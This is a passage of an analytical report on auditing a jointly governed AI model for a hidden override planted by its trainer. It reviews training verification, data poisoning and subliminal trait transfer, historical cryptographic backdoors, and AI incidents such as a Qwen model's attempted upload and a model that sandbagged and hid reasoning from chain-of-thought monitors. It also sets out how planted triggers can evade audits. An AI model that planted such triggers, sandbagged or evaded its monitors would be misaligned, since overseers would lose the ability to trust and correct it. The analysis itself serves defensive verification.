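*PoTS* (Seddik, Souihi and colleagues, 2025) describes Proof-of-Training-Steps, a way to check training while it is still going on. After each step, the auditor repeats the step for only the last layers of the network and compares those layers with the trainer's. When the trainer secretly replaced 10% of a batch with poisoned examples, the last layer differed noticeably more from the auditor's version in most of the models. In one model, the difference wasn't clear until half the batch was poisoned, although checking a few more layers helped.

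A could stay far below 10% by adding one poisoned example to each batch of several hundred. The method also assumes the auditor has the same hardware as the trainer, and if B has that hardware, it might as well repeat the full step and insist on identical weights.

### If A won't show its data

A may refuse to let its partners read military training data. The five governments could put the data and the machines in an isolated building that they all guard, or they could look for evidence that doesn't require anyone to see the data.

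A Trusted Platform Module, a chip found on most server motherboards, records hashes of the software as the machine starts. In *Verifiable Training of AI Models*, Aguirre and Millet (2024) used these chips for attestation, which here means signing a certificate that ties a fine-tuned model to the code and data that went into it. They overstate what this can do when they write that it would let a verifier confirm that fine-tuning introduced no backdoors. By their own account, their system doesn't yet address poisoned data or models, and no outsider has audited it.

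Attestation also requires the partners to trust the chip's designer instead of A. Srivastava and colleagues warn that all the guarantees fail if an attacker extracts the signing key from even one GPU. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues point out that a handful of companies own the designs of such hardware, which is awkward for an international agreement, especially if the chip's designer has its headquarters in A.

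A zero-knowledge proof shows mathematically that a computation was correct without revealing its private inputs. The trainer, A, would attach a proof to each training step, and B, another party that controls the model, could check it in seconds without seeing the data. The 2025 paper *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* describes proofs that fail if the trainer swaps in an unapproved example, skips an update or changes the settings.

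The proofs are difficult to produce. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reviews systems that produce them for LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small add-on. For models with 3 to 13 billion weights, proving one training step takes two to four minutes on a single GPU, about a thousand times as long as the step itself. If A taught the quorum rule in 10,000 steps of that size, proving them one after another would take two to four weeks. That seems practical, but the proofs wouldn't cover anything the model learned before the quorum rule. For full training, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that proofs would multiply the work by about 500,000.

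They think they can do far better by having A publish hashes of its intermediate results as it trains and then prove randomly chosen pieces. They estimate that this would slow A's training by 2% to 10% and that a working prototype would take about three years. Nobody has yet measured either figure on a real run. The design doesn't yet cover reinforcement learning, which A might well use to teach the quorum rule.

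A proof can also be about the finished model. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) describes a way to prove that a committed model achieves a claimed score on examples an auditor has chosen. This takes much less computation than proving how the model was trained, but it is still acceptance testing, so it would reveal a trigger only if the auditor's examples contained it.

| Method | Largest model tested | Reported cost |
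|---|---|---|
| Memory test (Choi and colleagues) | 1 billion weights | 1.3% of the cost of training, plus any repeated segments |
| Last layers only (Seddik and colleagues) | 1.5 billion, fine-tuning | As little as a third of the time of a training step |
| Exact repetition (Srivastava and colleagues) | 117 million | 1.2 to 1.4 times the usual training time for the trainer, 1.3 to 1.7 for the auditor |
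| Attestation (Aguirre and Millet) | Fine-tuning demonstration | Not reported |
| Zero-knowledge proof (Xia and colleagues) | 13 billion, LoRA only | About 1,000 times the time of a training step |

A model that commands drones would probably be much larger than any of these. Repetition is the method least likely to fail at that size, because it needs only money and careful engineering, not new mathematics.

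### A faithful run of a poisoned recipe

All these methods test whether A followed the training recipe. If the override is in the recipe, A can follow the recipe exactly and pass every check, and the partners will have signed the hash of the poisoned data.

They would have to find the poison before signing, and there might be very little of it. Souly and colleagues trained 72 models from scratch with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents mixed into the data. A hundred documents failed, but 250 were enough at every model size, even though the largest model was trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the training data for the largest model, which had 13 billion weights. If the other documents were about as long as the poisoned ones, a team that read 100,000 randomly chosen documents from that data would have about a 15% chance of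 seeing even one poisoned document.

The partners can do much better with software that searches for actions taken without three approvals, or with an AI monitor like Lamerton and Roger's. The backdoor in Souly and colleagues' experiment was also very simple, since the trigger only made the model produce gibberish, and they didn't test whether it would survive later fine-tuning.

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) poisoned 0.1% of the text used to pretrain three models, then used only clean data to train the models as agents that operate a computer. The trigger was meant to make the agent run a command chosen by the attacker. With the largest model, 92.7% of prompts containing the trigger produced the command at least once in 32 attempts. On similar prompts without the trigger, the command appeared in at most 0.06% of answers.

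The figure fell to 51.9% for the middle model and 13.1% for the smallest, which had 0.6 billion weights against the largest model's 4 billion. Hu and colleagues worry that still larger models will be more vulnerable, though three sizes are too few to establish this. The trigger also mattered. The high figures are for file paths that contained a company's name, including paths the models had never seen in training. When the trigger was a string of rare characters, the largest model's rate was only 10.5%. A might therefore get a more durable override from something that belongs in an order, such as the name of an airfield, than from a password. Reviewers would also be less likely to notice such a trigger in the data.

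Clean training can deactivate a backdoor. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), training on clean examples of preferred and rejected answers deactivated a backdoor that an attacker had planted during fine-tuning. But A could test training recipes in private and submit only one whose override survived.

### Data that carries a trait nobody can see

Reading every document might still not be enough. Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 that a model can pass on a trait through data unrelated to that trait, which is called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the basic experiment. The researchers tell one model, the teacher, that it loves cats and have it continue lists of numbers. They keep only the numbers and train a second model, the student, on them. The student then names cats more often than before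 when asked for its favourite animal.

If an override could be passed on this way, A could generate part of the training data with a model that already had the override, and B would find only numbers when searching that data.

Nief and colleagues doubt that the channel is reliable. In their experiments, the effect disappeared when they trained all of the student's weights instead of a LoRA add-on. It also depended on the system prompt, the standing instruction that comes before a conversation. One student named wolves in 50.4% of its answers when the system prompt was the same as in training, but in only 12.9% when there was none, compared with 8.9% before training. This dependence on context helps A, who wants a trait that appears only when triggered, though it would hinder an attacker who wanted the trait to appear everywhere.

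Other work suggests that ordinary prose, like numbers, can carry traits from a teacher model to its students. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), the teacher paraphrased text, and students trained on the paraphrases picked up its preference for dolphins. The students' preference rose by 19.1 percentage points when the text was unrelated to dolphins and by 18.1 when it contradicted the preference. The paper concludes that filtering data by content appears insufficient.

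It is less clear whether the teacher and student must be related. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer between two model families. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) cites work in which prose did carry a trait from one architecture to another.

A teacher model can also pass on a trait without writing any of the training data. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a judge model with a hidden preference only scored the student's answers, and the student still picked up the preference. The researchers detected no transfer when the judge was a different model. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) mentions that a trait can also pass through the choice of which examples to include.

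Almost all of these experiments transmit a preference for some animal, and none appears to transmit a rule as specific as "obey A when the password is present". The risk to the five governments is therefore speculative, but it is also fairly easy to reduce. They could record which model wrote or scored each part of the data, and refuse anything from a model whose own training they hadn't checked. They could also generate artificial data with an unrelated model and choose examples by a published rule. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) claims that its method identifies and prevents the transfer of hidden traits without harming the student's performance. The method would be a useful addition if it works against a trainer who expects it.

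### Tools that tamper with what they build

The partners might inspect every line of A's training code and still miss a change made by the software that runs it. Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, explained how in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*.

A compiler is a program that translates the source code programmers write into instructions that a machine can run. Thompson imagined a compiler that detects when it is translating the program that checks passwords and adds a secret password to it. Anyone who read the compiler's source code would see this trick, so he added a second one, which detects when the compiler is translating a new version of itself and inserts both tricks into the result. He could then delete both from the source code. Every later compiler would still contain them, but nobody could find them by reading the source.

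In a checked run, the same thing could happen in the compiler, in the library that does the matrix arithmetic, or in the software that controls the GPUs. If B repeats the run with the same tools as A, the check won't reveal the tampering, because the tools alter both runs in the same way and the two sets of weights match perfectly.

The computer scientist David A. Wheeler later described a defence for compilers. The tester compiles the suspect compiler's source code with an unrelated compiler, then uses the result to compile the same source again. If the suspect compiler has not been tampered with, the final output should match it bit for bit. The partners could likewise repeat A's training with software they had written themselves, on another company's chips. But independent tools round differently, so the weights would no longer match exactly, and B would again have to accept an approximate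 match. The method of Srivastava and colleagues might reduce the differences, though they tried it only on GPUs from one manufacturer, with the same training software on each.

A reasonable compromise would be for B to repeat the whole run with A's tools and require identical weights, then repeat a sample of single steps with its own tools and look for differences too large to be rounding errors. Rounding errors have little time to grow over a single step.

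AI systems that write training code create a similar problem. An AI that writes the code for A's training run could add the override without anyone in A's government knowing, and a second copy of the same AI, used to review the code, might let it through. People can at least read the code. If the AI also writes the training examples, inspectors would see clean data, but the trait would still pass to the next model through subliminal learning, which is closer to what Thompson described.

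### Who watches the run?

All these checks depend on someone outside A's control carrying them out. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson and colleagues recommend that developers audit their models for secret loyalties and keep security tight enough to stop insiders from creating them. These controls would have to bind executives too, even though executives can normally overrule a security officer.

The five governments could start by dividing the duties. A might write the code while B assembles the data, C runs the machines and D picks at random which parts of the training to repeat. No government would then control the whole process, but B could poison the data because it alone would handle it. Every change to the data or code should therefore need approval from at least two other governments, and a permanent log should record who requested the change and who approved it.

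Adding reviewers helps only if they make different mistakes. If each of three reviewers has a 60% chance of noticing a poisoned example, and they work independently, the chance that at least one notices is about 94%. If all three use the same AI to pick out the examples that deserve attention, that chance may be little better than 60%.

Independent auditors would need to be present during training, because some evidence is lost unless someone saves it at the time. AI companies have begun to promise this access. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for outside evaluators embedded in AI companies, and Anthropic committed to accepting them. The news agency ANI reported the same month that Sam Altman had pledged the same for OpenAI. A White House accord that six technology companies signed in late September also provides for an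 external auditor, according to the Associated Press, but the accord is voluntary.

How much such an evaluator could tell B depends on what the company lets them see. With only the finished model, they could repeat the audits and scans B can already do. For a checked run, they would need the training data, the log of changes, the checkpoints and enough computing power to repeat the training. A company's voluntary promise gives B no right to any of these, so the partners would have to write access to them into the treaty before A starts training.

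## Recorded cases of hidden access and suspected backdoors

Thompson explained in his lecture what a toolmaker could do to everyone who relies on its tools. By then, two intelligence services had owned a leading supplier of cipher machines for fourteen years, and dozens of governments were using its products to send secrets.

### Crypto AG

Crypto AG was a Swiss company whose machines scrambled messages so that only someone with the right key could read them. More than 120 countries bought the machines, including Iran, India, Pakistan and several Latin American military governments. Many customers trusted the company partly because Switzerland was neutral.

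In 1970 the CIA and the BND, West Germany's foreign intelligence service, secretly bought Crypto AG through a foundation in Liechtenstein. The United States already had influence over the company. Its founder, Boris Hagelin, had agreed in the 1950s to limit which countries could buy his best machines, and by 1967 the company was selling an electronic model whose inner workings came from the NSA, the American codebreaking agency. After the purchase, the company sold secure machines to a few friendly governments and weakened ones to everyone else.

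A cipher machine of this kind combines the message with a long stream of characters that should look random. In the weakened machines, the stream had enough of a pattern for the NSA to break the messages quickly. The customers owned the machines and could take them apart, but there was no hidden transmitter to find. Every message still decrypted correctly, so the machines passed any test of whether they worked, much as A's model would pass the other governments' acceptance tests.

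Some of the company's own engineers noticed. Peter Frutiger apparently repaired Syria's machines without permission, and the company fired him in 1977 after the NSA complained that it could no longer read Syrian messages. Mengia Caflisch, hired the following year, worked out with colleagues how to break some of the machines. She then designed a much stronger algorithm, and the factory made about fifty machines with it before managers intervened.

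Crypto AG's customers also had suspicions. Argentina complained after the Falklands War in 1982, but a company adviser who secretly worked for the intelligence services persuaded it that its main machines were unbreakable. In 1986 President Reagan described the contents of Libyan messages about a bombing in Berlin. This alarmed Iran, which knew that Libya also bought from Crypto AG. In 1992 Iran arrested Hans Bühler, a Crypto AG salesman, and held him for nine months. Bühler knew nothing about the arrangement, but he began asking questions after his release, and newspapers published detailed allegations in the mid-1990s. Several countries suspended their contracts, though Iran soon resumed buying.

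The BND sold its share in the early 1990s, and the CIA stayed until 2018. No customer proved the operation's existence by inspecting a machine. Proof came only in February 2020, when the *Washington Post* and the broadcasters ZDF and SRF reported on internal CIA and BND histories of the operation.

The targets included members of NATO, so being A's ally would not protect B. The NSA used its access every day for decades, though, and each use risked a remark like Reagan's. A might use its hidden override only once, so its partners would get no such hints beforehand.

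### Dual_EC_DRBG

Dual_EC_DRBG, whose entire design was public, was a method for generating the random numbers that encryption software needs for its keys. The NSA designed it, and the US standards agency NIST published it in 2006 as one of four approved methods.

The method uses an elliptic curve, a set of points that can be added together. Multiplying a point by a number *s*, which means adding the point to itself *s* times, is easy. Working out *s* from the result is believed to be infeasible. The generator keeps a secret number *s*, its state, and at each step it computes

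- output = *x*(*sQ*), without the first 16 bits;
- next state = *x*(*sP*).

Here *x* means the first coordinate of a point, and *P* and *Q* are two fixed points printed in the standard. Some number *e* always satisfies *P* = *eQ*. Nobody can feasibly calculate *e* from *P* and *Q*, but whoever chose the points could have picked *e* first, and could then break the generator as follows.

1. Take one output and try all 65,536 possibilities for the missing 16 bits. This gives a short list of candidates for the point *sQ*.
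2. Multiply each candidate by *e*. For the right one, *e*(*sQ*) = *s*(*eQ*) = *sP*, which gives the next state.
3. Use the following output to see which candidate was right, then predict every later number.

Two researchers at Certicom described this possibility in a patent application in 2005. Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft presented it publicly in 2007, but said they weren't accusing anyone of planting a backdoor. They couldn't have proved that anyone had, because the number *e* exists whether or not anybody knows it. Users could have generated their own *Q* by a public random procedure, but products had to use the printed points to get government certification.

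The method stayed in the standard for years after that warning. In September 2013 the *New York Times* reported that documents leaked by former NSA contractor Edward Snowden appeared to confirm that the agency had planted a weakness in it. Within days, NIST advised people to stop using the method, and later withdrew it. That December, Reuters reported that the security company RSA had accepted $10 million from the NSA to make Dual_EC the default in one of its products. RSA denied knowingly weakening anything. It had used the method as its default since 2004, so any access through that product lasted about nine years. The case against the NSA is strong but still circumstantial, because no one has published *e*.

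Cryptographers had good reason to reject Dual_EC in 2007 without proving that anyone held the key, and the same reasoning applies to an unexplained block of weights in A's model. A joint random seed, like the one for the checked training run, would also be the right way to generate constants like *Q*.

Intruders can also take over hidden access. The firewall maker Juniper Networks used Dual_EC with its own *Q*. In 2012 intruders replaced that *Q* in Juniper's code with another, which would have let them read private traffic if they knew the matching *e*. Juniper disclosed the intrusion only in December 2015. Someone who broke into A's systems could likewise take over an override that A had planted for itself, and A would probably be reluctant to warn its partners.

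### Grok 4 and Elon Musk's opinions

In July 2025, users of Grok 4, a chat model from Elon Musk's company xAI, noticed that it sometimes looked up Musk's opinions before answering controversial questions. When one user asked which side it supported in the Israeli-Palestinian conflict, it searched the social network X for Musk's posts on the subject. Users could see this because Grok displayed its searches.

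When asked for its opinion, xAI's Grok looked for what xAI or Musk had said. This raised the suspicion that xAI had told it to do so in the system prompt, but the programmer Simon Willison got the model to print its system prompt and found no such instruction. xAI said the model had reasoned that an AI has no opinions, and had then looked for xAI's or Musk's views so that it could agree with the company. xAI changed the system prompt to tell Grok to rely on its own analysis.

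This explanation is plausible, and the searches were done openly, which is evidence against a deliberate secret. But outsiders couldn't check the explanation because they had no access to the training data. If xAI was right, a model can come to favour its maker without anyone intending it, because it has learned who made it. A quorum-trained AI would probably also learn which government trained it, so even if B is sure that A is honest, B should test whether the AI defers to A.

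An instruction did cause an earlier incident, in May 2025, when Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. xAI said that someone had changed the system prompt without authorisation and bypassed the company's review process. It then began publishing its prompts. That remedy works because a prompt is ordinary text, and the five governments could similarly require that every copy of their model receive the same published prompt.

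### The alleged backdoor in Claude

On 8 July 2026, China's National Vulnerability Database, a platform run by the industry ministry, warned of a "security backdoor" in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. According to Global Times' *China issues warning over backdoor security risks in Anthropic's AI coding tool*, the statement alleged that a built-in monitoring mechanism in versions 2.1.91 to 2.1.196 could send users' region and identity identifiers to remote servers without their consent. The agency told users to uninstall these versions or upgrade.

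A Reddit post had made the allegation public the week before, Huang reported in *China Says It Has Found Security Vulnerabilities in Anthropic's Claude Code*. Anthropic didn't respond to requests for comment on the Chinese statement, but one of its engineers, Thariq Shihipar, had already responded on X to the earlier reports. According to CBS News' *China warns of "security backdoor" in Anthropic AI coding tool*, he called the code an experiment, begun in March, to stop unauthorised resellers and protect against distillation, which here means training a rival model on Claude's answers. He said Anthropic had since found better protections and would remove the code in the next day's release.

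Alibaba, the Chinese technology company, banned its employees from using Claude Code at work from 10 July. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, attributes the ban to the database's finding, but Global Times cites a Reuters report of the ban dated 3 July, five days before the official warning. The two companies were already in dispute because Anthropic had accused Alibaba of distilling its models.

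The two sides agree that Anthropic added code to identify certain users, but disagree about whether this was a security threat or a defence against abuse. "Backdoor" seems a poor description, because the reports describe information being sent out, not a way for Anthropic to take control. "Software flaw" isn't quite right either, since Anthropic added the code on purpose, apparently without users knowing.

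The code was in the program around the model, not in the model's weights. The program runs on users' own computers, where they can examine it and watch its network traffic, and the code became public within about four months. The case shows that a leading AI company has shipped an undisclosed feature aimed at particular users, but it is not evidence of a trigger in Claude itself.

### Warnings about Chinese models

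American officials have worried for some time that Chinese AI models contain hidden backdoors. Many of these models are open-weight, so anyone can download them. Fedasiuk (2026), in *China's AI Is Spreading Fast. Here's How to Stop the Security Risks*, puts their share of global AI workloads at 1% in late 2024 and 30% a year later. He discusses backdoors as something these models might contain.

There is little public evidence of planted backdoors. Semafor's *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* reports that officials fear hidden backdoors could extract information from users, but that nobody has established this with solid evidence. *No security backdoor has been publicly documented in a major Chinese AI* (Drecksler, 2026) summarizes an August 2026 report by Viola Zhou for the news site Rest of World, which said that no one had ever publicly documented a security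 backdoor in a major Chinese model.

The Indian Express' *Alibaba's AI model tried to 'secretly' reach China server* reports that in October the US Department of Homeland Security ordered federal civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products from their systems. A government can reasonably refuse a product without proof that anyone has tampered with it, so such a refusal shouldn't count as evidence of tampering.

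Researchers have documented political bias in Chinese models much better than hidden triggers. *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* (2026) describes a test in which Interpretic AI asked one of Alibaba's Qwen models 113 politically sensitive questions in Chinese. Another AI model judged 98 of the answers to be censored. Such bias is easy to find because it shows up on ordinary questions. According to Just Security, Chinese models are also especially susceptible to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads. Any attacker can exploit this security flaw, whereas a private override works only for its owner.

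### When the client's name changes the code

Two tests of Qwen3-Coder, Alibaba's programming model, come closer to evidence of a trigger. In May 2026 the consultancy Booz Allen (2026) ran more than 2,800 trials on four Chinese models and one American one, varying who appeared to be asking for the code. SimIS's *What's in America's Code?* (2026) reports that three of the Chinese models wrote significantly more vulnerable code for users who seemed to work for the US government. Qwen3-Coder's code was about 130% more vulnerable. But the test included only one American model, so it can't establish how common such differences are outside China.

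The security company Hirundo published a more controlled experiment in October. It asked Qwen3-Coder to write the same web service many times, changing only the sentence that named the client, and then ran standard attacks on the results. The services were exploitable 70% of the time when the client was a US defence contractor and 59% when it was a Chinese one. *Chinese AI Model Writes More Hackable Code When Told It's for US* (Arghire, 2026) reports this as a relative difference of 19%. When the prompt also included security instructions, the rate was 74% for the American contractor and 59% for a neutral client.

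Hirundo acknowledged that its study couldn't establish whether anyone had planted the gap on purpose. The model might have picked up the association from its training data, as it might any other prejudice. Hirundo tested one model on one task, which it chose because the gap was clearest there in a small trial of eleven tasks. It also sells repairs for open-weight models. *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* found no independent replication by 1 November.

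A gap of this size would make a poor override because it only shifts the odds, but it could still help A by affecting which actions the model judges consequential. Suppose the model treats a borderline drone movement as routine 70% of the time when it favours A and 59% of the time when it favours D. With about 290 requests for each government, B would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. That is a manageable test, and it doesn't depend on a lucky guess as a password search does.

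### An upload to Beijing

Another case from October shows how hard a single suspicious action can be to interpret. The Canadian AI company Cohere asked Qwen3.8-Flash-Next to write a rule for detecting malicious downloads. The model ruled out using external tools in its written reasoning, but then tried to send a short test string to an Alibaba Cloud server in Beijing. The attempt failed because the test environment had no internet connection.

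Cohere saw an Alibaba model try to send data to a Beijing server in fewer than one in 100,000 of the model's actions, according to IBTimes UK's *Alibaba AI Model Secretly Tried To Send Data To Beijing Server*. Other researchers proposed an innocent explanation. They said Alibaba probably trained the model on thousands of practice tasks, and if many involved saving files to Alibaba's own servers, the model could have learned the habit. They also objected that in later tests Cohere had prompted the model with the start of a network command. Cohere replied that the original attempt happened without such a prompt, and it published the records. Cohere competes with Alibaba, but it didn't claim to know whether anyone had intended the behaviour.

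The innocent explanation seems more likely, because a spy would have little use for a model that sends test strings at random moments. If B caught A's model taking a single unauthorised action, B could at least look for that behaviour in the training data, which Cohere couldn't do because it didn't have the data.

These incidents differ in where the cause lay and in how an outsider could find it.

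| | Where the cause is | How an outsider could find it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction in a system prompt | Text sent to the model | Read the prompt | Grok, May 2025 |
| Undisclosed software feature | Program around the model | Read the code, watch the network | Claude Code |
| Bias | Weights | Compare answers to ordinary questions | Qwen on Chinese politics |
| Unplanned habit | Weights | Watch many actions, search the training data | Grok 4, by xAI's account |
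| Planted model backdoor | Weights | No reliable method | No confirmed case in a major deployed model |

### What the absence of known cases means

The lack of known cases in the last row of the table is strong evidence that planted backdoors are rare only if such backdoors are likely to be discovered, and the experiments on random passwords suggest that they aren't. Suppose that trainers had planted 50 overrides in deployed models, and that each had a 1% chance of becoming public by now. The chance that the public would know of none is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%. If each had a 20% chance of becoming public, that figure would be about 1 in 70,000.

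Crypto AG and Dual_EC also can't be used to estimate how often hidden access is planted, because they are known only through exposure and the operations that stayed secret can't be counted. They do show that capable states have been willing to plant hidden access in products that others relied on for their security, though in the case of Dual_EC this is very probable rather than certain.

The public cannot count on developers to disclose a case. Colville's *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity* notes that Chinese rules require companies to report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities but not to the public, and that the United States has no comprehensive federal rule guaranteeing public disclosure. A developer that had planted an override for its government would have even less reason to disclose it.

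Crypto AG's secret owners kept control for 48 years, and detailed press allegations appeared only more than two decades into that period. Large language models, by comparison, have been in wide use for only a few years.

Outside mathematicians found the weakness in Dual_EC, and engineers found some of those in Crypto AG's machines, but the strongest evidence connecting these weaknesses to the intelligence services came from leaked internal documents. The partners might therefore learn more from one of A's engineers than from another year of scanning the model. Their treaty could promise asylum and a large reward to anyone who proves that the model has an override. That would help only if someone besides the person who ordered the override knew about it, and perhaps nobody else would if A's AI systems planted it.

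## Expert arguments about detection, and how a doubtful party could weigh the evidence

B can't count on an informant, so it has to judge how far it can trust its own checks. Some researchers are fairly hopeful about them. Dave Banerjee argued in May 2026 that secret loyalties are strictly easier to defend against than misalignment, in which a model picks up harmful goals by accident during training. A secret loyalty has a human author, and Banerjee thinks this helps defenders in five ways. They can rehearse the attack, watch the people who would order it, compare models from different developers, shut out a culprit after catching them once, and work through a short list of possible principals. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* likewise calls the specific principal a "tractable defensive foothold".

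Banerjee mostly considers an AI company with a disloyal insider or a foreign intruder. Somebody at the company presumably wants to find the tampering and controls the records that would reveal it. In the five-party case, the suspect is the trainer, which controls those records.

"Strictly easier" also seems too strong. Accidental misalignment comes from a training process that wasn't designed to evade the auditors, whereas A can test its model against their published tools before delivering it.

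### Rehearsing the attack

If B has as much skill and computing power as A, it can plant overrides of its own, study the traces they leave, and look for the same traces in A's model. Banerjee adds that an attacker will usually want to know whether the planting worked, so some test for the loyalty must exist, and the defenders might find it too. He says only that this is possible, not that it is likely.

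A can test a password trigger by typing the password and seeing whether the model obeys. B can't run this test without knowing the password, and if the trigger is a signature, even full knowledge of A's method wouldn't help B.

Knowing the method may not be enough to clean the training data either. Banerjee and Aarne describe an attack called Phantom Transfer, in which an AI judge fails to filter out the poisoned examples even when the defenders tell it exactly how the attack works and what the planted behaviour looks like. They also describe "inductive backdoors", which a model acquires by generalising from data that need not contain either the trigger or the behaviour. If A could plant an override this way, B's search for actions with fewer than three approvals would find nothing.

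A team planting a secret loyalty has an advantage if it has seen the tests meant to detect it. In AXRP's *46*, a podcast interview on AI-enabled coups, Tom Davidson says that a company could teach a secretly loyal model to pass the company's own tests. He thinks the model could then pass outside auditors' unseen tests, because those would be much less sophisticated. The team planting the loyalty wouldn't need an accomplice among the testers if it could read their code, so Davidson recommends keeping the two groups apart.

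B should therefore keep some of its tests secret from A and run them on its own machines. B would also need AI tools about as good as A's. If A leads the world in AI, which may be why the partners chose it as trainer, B probably won't have tools that good.

### Watching the people who give the orders

Banerjee expects attackers to have AI systems do the tampering, since a sophisticated hidden loyalty would probably be too difficult for one researcher to train alone. The attacker must then tell the AI what to do, in more or less ordinary language, and that message will be in a log. Defenders could read the logs even if AI systems had become too clever to monitor directly.

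A hidden override is much simpler than the loyalties Banerjee worries about most. Lamerton and Roger needed fewer than 900 examples to make a model respond to a fixed sentence, and a couple of engineers could write those without an AI's help. Party A also owns the logs. Banerjee and Aarne point out that senior executives can justify unusual access as a business need and influence the internal review. A government could do the same and also classify the logs.

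The partners could insist that every instruction to the AI systems building the model go to all five governments at once, so that A couldn't edit the record later. This would catch a careless A, but it would miss a conversation in A's defence ministry or a set of training examples that A had prepared elsewhere.

### One discovery, and a short list of suspects

A company that catches an employee planting a loyalty in a model can dismiss and prosecute them, and other companies won't hire them. The company can then retrain the model with more confidence. By contrast, a developer that catches one accidentally misaligned model may well get another from the next training run. Banerjee concedes that the argument is weaker for states, which are hard to prosecute or shut out of a network.

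If B finds the override even once, the other four governments could still take the training away from A and start again. But they have to find it before A uses it, because A may need to use it only once.

Banerjee estimates that there are about 25 high-priority principals, such as senior officials and heads of AI companies, and 500 to 2,000 more if the list includes technical insiders. The five governments' list could be shorter. A short list would help a great deal if the model had to infer from context whether it was dealing with A, because B could impersonate A and see how the model responded. But a password identifies A without context, and most of Lamerton and Roger's attempts failed even when the auditors knew the principal.

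*A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* adds that a narrow loyalty may be harder to detect in the model's internals, because it can work through a direct association between trigger and response. So the override's only disadvantage is that everybody already suspects A, which is the disadvantage that matters least to A.

### A model that writes down less of its reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers use monitors to read this "chain of thought". Banerjee compares a monitored model to a sleeper agent permanently attached to a brain scanner while a team looks for suspicious thoughts. He expects monitoring to become harder as models improve, but considers it an advantage that defenders don't have against human spies.

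That advantage had shrunk by September. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra, reports that the model controls what it writes in its chain of thought better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to include incriminating information there. When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could deliberately underperform on tests undetected and sometimes completed sabotage tasks unnoticed.

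OpenAI's system card, as quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, also reports a decline on the company's standard monitorability tests, which include conditions where nobody encourages the model to hide anything. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks* reports that in one test, just telling Astra a monitor was present could make it shorten its reasoning disproportionately. The technology news site The Stack quotes Tomek Korbak, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, as saying that this kind of monitoring "has no good substitute now".

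OpenAI offers some reassurance, noting that the evidence of evasion comes largely from tests in which it told Astra to evade monitors. In a simulation using more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor. OpenAI also found no sign that Astra was hiding messages in innocent-looking reasoning, which suggests that the model can evade monitors mainly on tasks that need little reasoning.

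Those caveats are less comforting for B, though. A model that conceals its reasoning only when told to is reasonably safe with an honest trainer, but a trainer who had planted an override would tell it to. Obeying a password also takes very little reasoning, so a monitor might find nothing incriminating even if the model wrote down everything it "thought". The decline matters more for an override that depends on the situation, because the model would have to recognise that situation and might otherwise mention it.

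### What a clean audit is worth

B could put rough numbers on its doubts. The ones below are purely illustrative.

Suppose B starts with a 10% suspicion that the model has an override. Its audit catches 70% of overrides and never raises a false alarm. If the audit finds nothing, the remaining chance of an override is

(0.10 × 0.30) / (0.10 × 0.30 + 0.90) = 3.2%.

The numerator is the chance that an override exists and the audit missed it. The denominator adds the chance that no override exists. The arithmetic is easier with odds. B starts with odds of 1 to 9 that there is an override, and each clean audit multiplies those odds by 0.3.

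| Audits, all clean | Odds of an override | Chance of an override |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 to 9 | 10% |
| One | 1 to 30 | 3.2% |
| Two, independent | 1 to 100 | 1.0% |
| Two, with the same blind spots | 1 to 30 | 3.2% |

The last row is the most worrying case, because the second audit misses exactly what the first one missed and so gives B no new information. Two teams that ask the model similar questions, or rely on the same AI to read the answers, may be close to this case. A search of the training data and a scan of the weights would be less likely to miss the same things, particularly if different governments carried them out with different tools.

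Whether 3.2% is low enough depends on what B could lose. Suppose A would use any override it had, and B would then lose fifty times as much as it would gain from an honest arrangement. On average, B gains by joining only if the chance of an override is below 1 in 51, or about 2%. One clean audit therefore wouldn't justify joining, but a second would, provided it was independent enough of the first.

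False alarms make both results less informative. If the audit also flags 20% of honest models, a clean result leaves a 4% chance of an override, and an alarm raises the chance to only 28%. B might reasonably refuse a model with a 28% chance of an override, but it would have trouble persuading C, D and E that A had planted one. The blue team in Taylor and colleagues' sandbagging game labelled all three honest models as dishonest, so assuming a false-alarm rate of zero is optimistic.

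The 70% detection rate is the weakest number. Researchers measure detection rates on overrides that somebody happened to plant, whereas A chooses its override after learning what it can about the audit. Suppose an audit catches every override triggered by a situation and none triggered by a random password. If situations triggered 70% of B's practice overrides, B would record a 70% detection rate. A would pick a password, and a clean result would then leave B's suspicion at 10%, where it began.

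B can't measure the starting figure either. When AXRP asked Davidson for the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States, he said about 10% and called the number "very made up". B's estimate of A's honesty would be a similar guess. The calculation still helps B compare options, since it shows that a second audit of a different kind is worth much more than a repeat of the first.

### Training the model together

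If the audits leave too much doubt, the partners could change the arrangement so that they depend less on A's honesty. The most obvious change is to train the model jointly, with all five governments approving the data and code and checking the training run.

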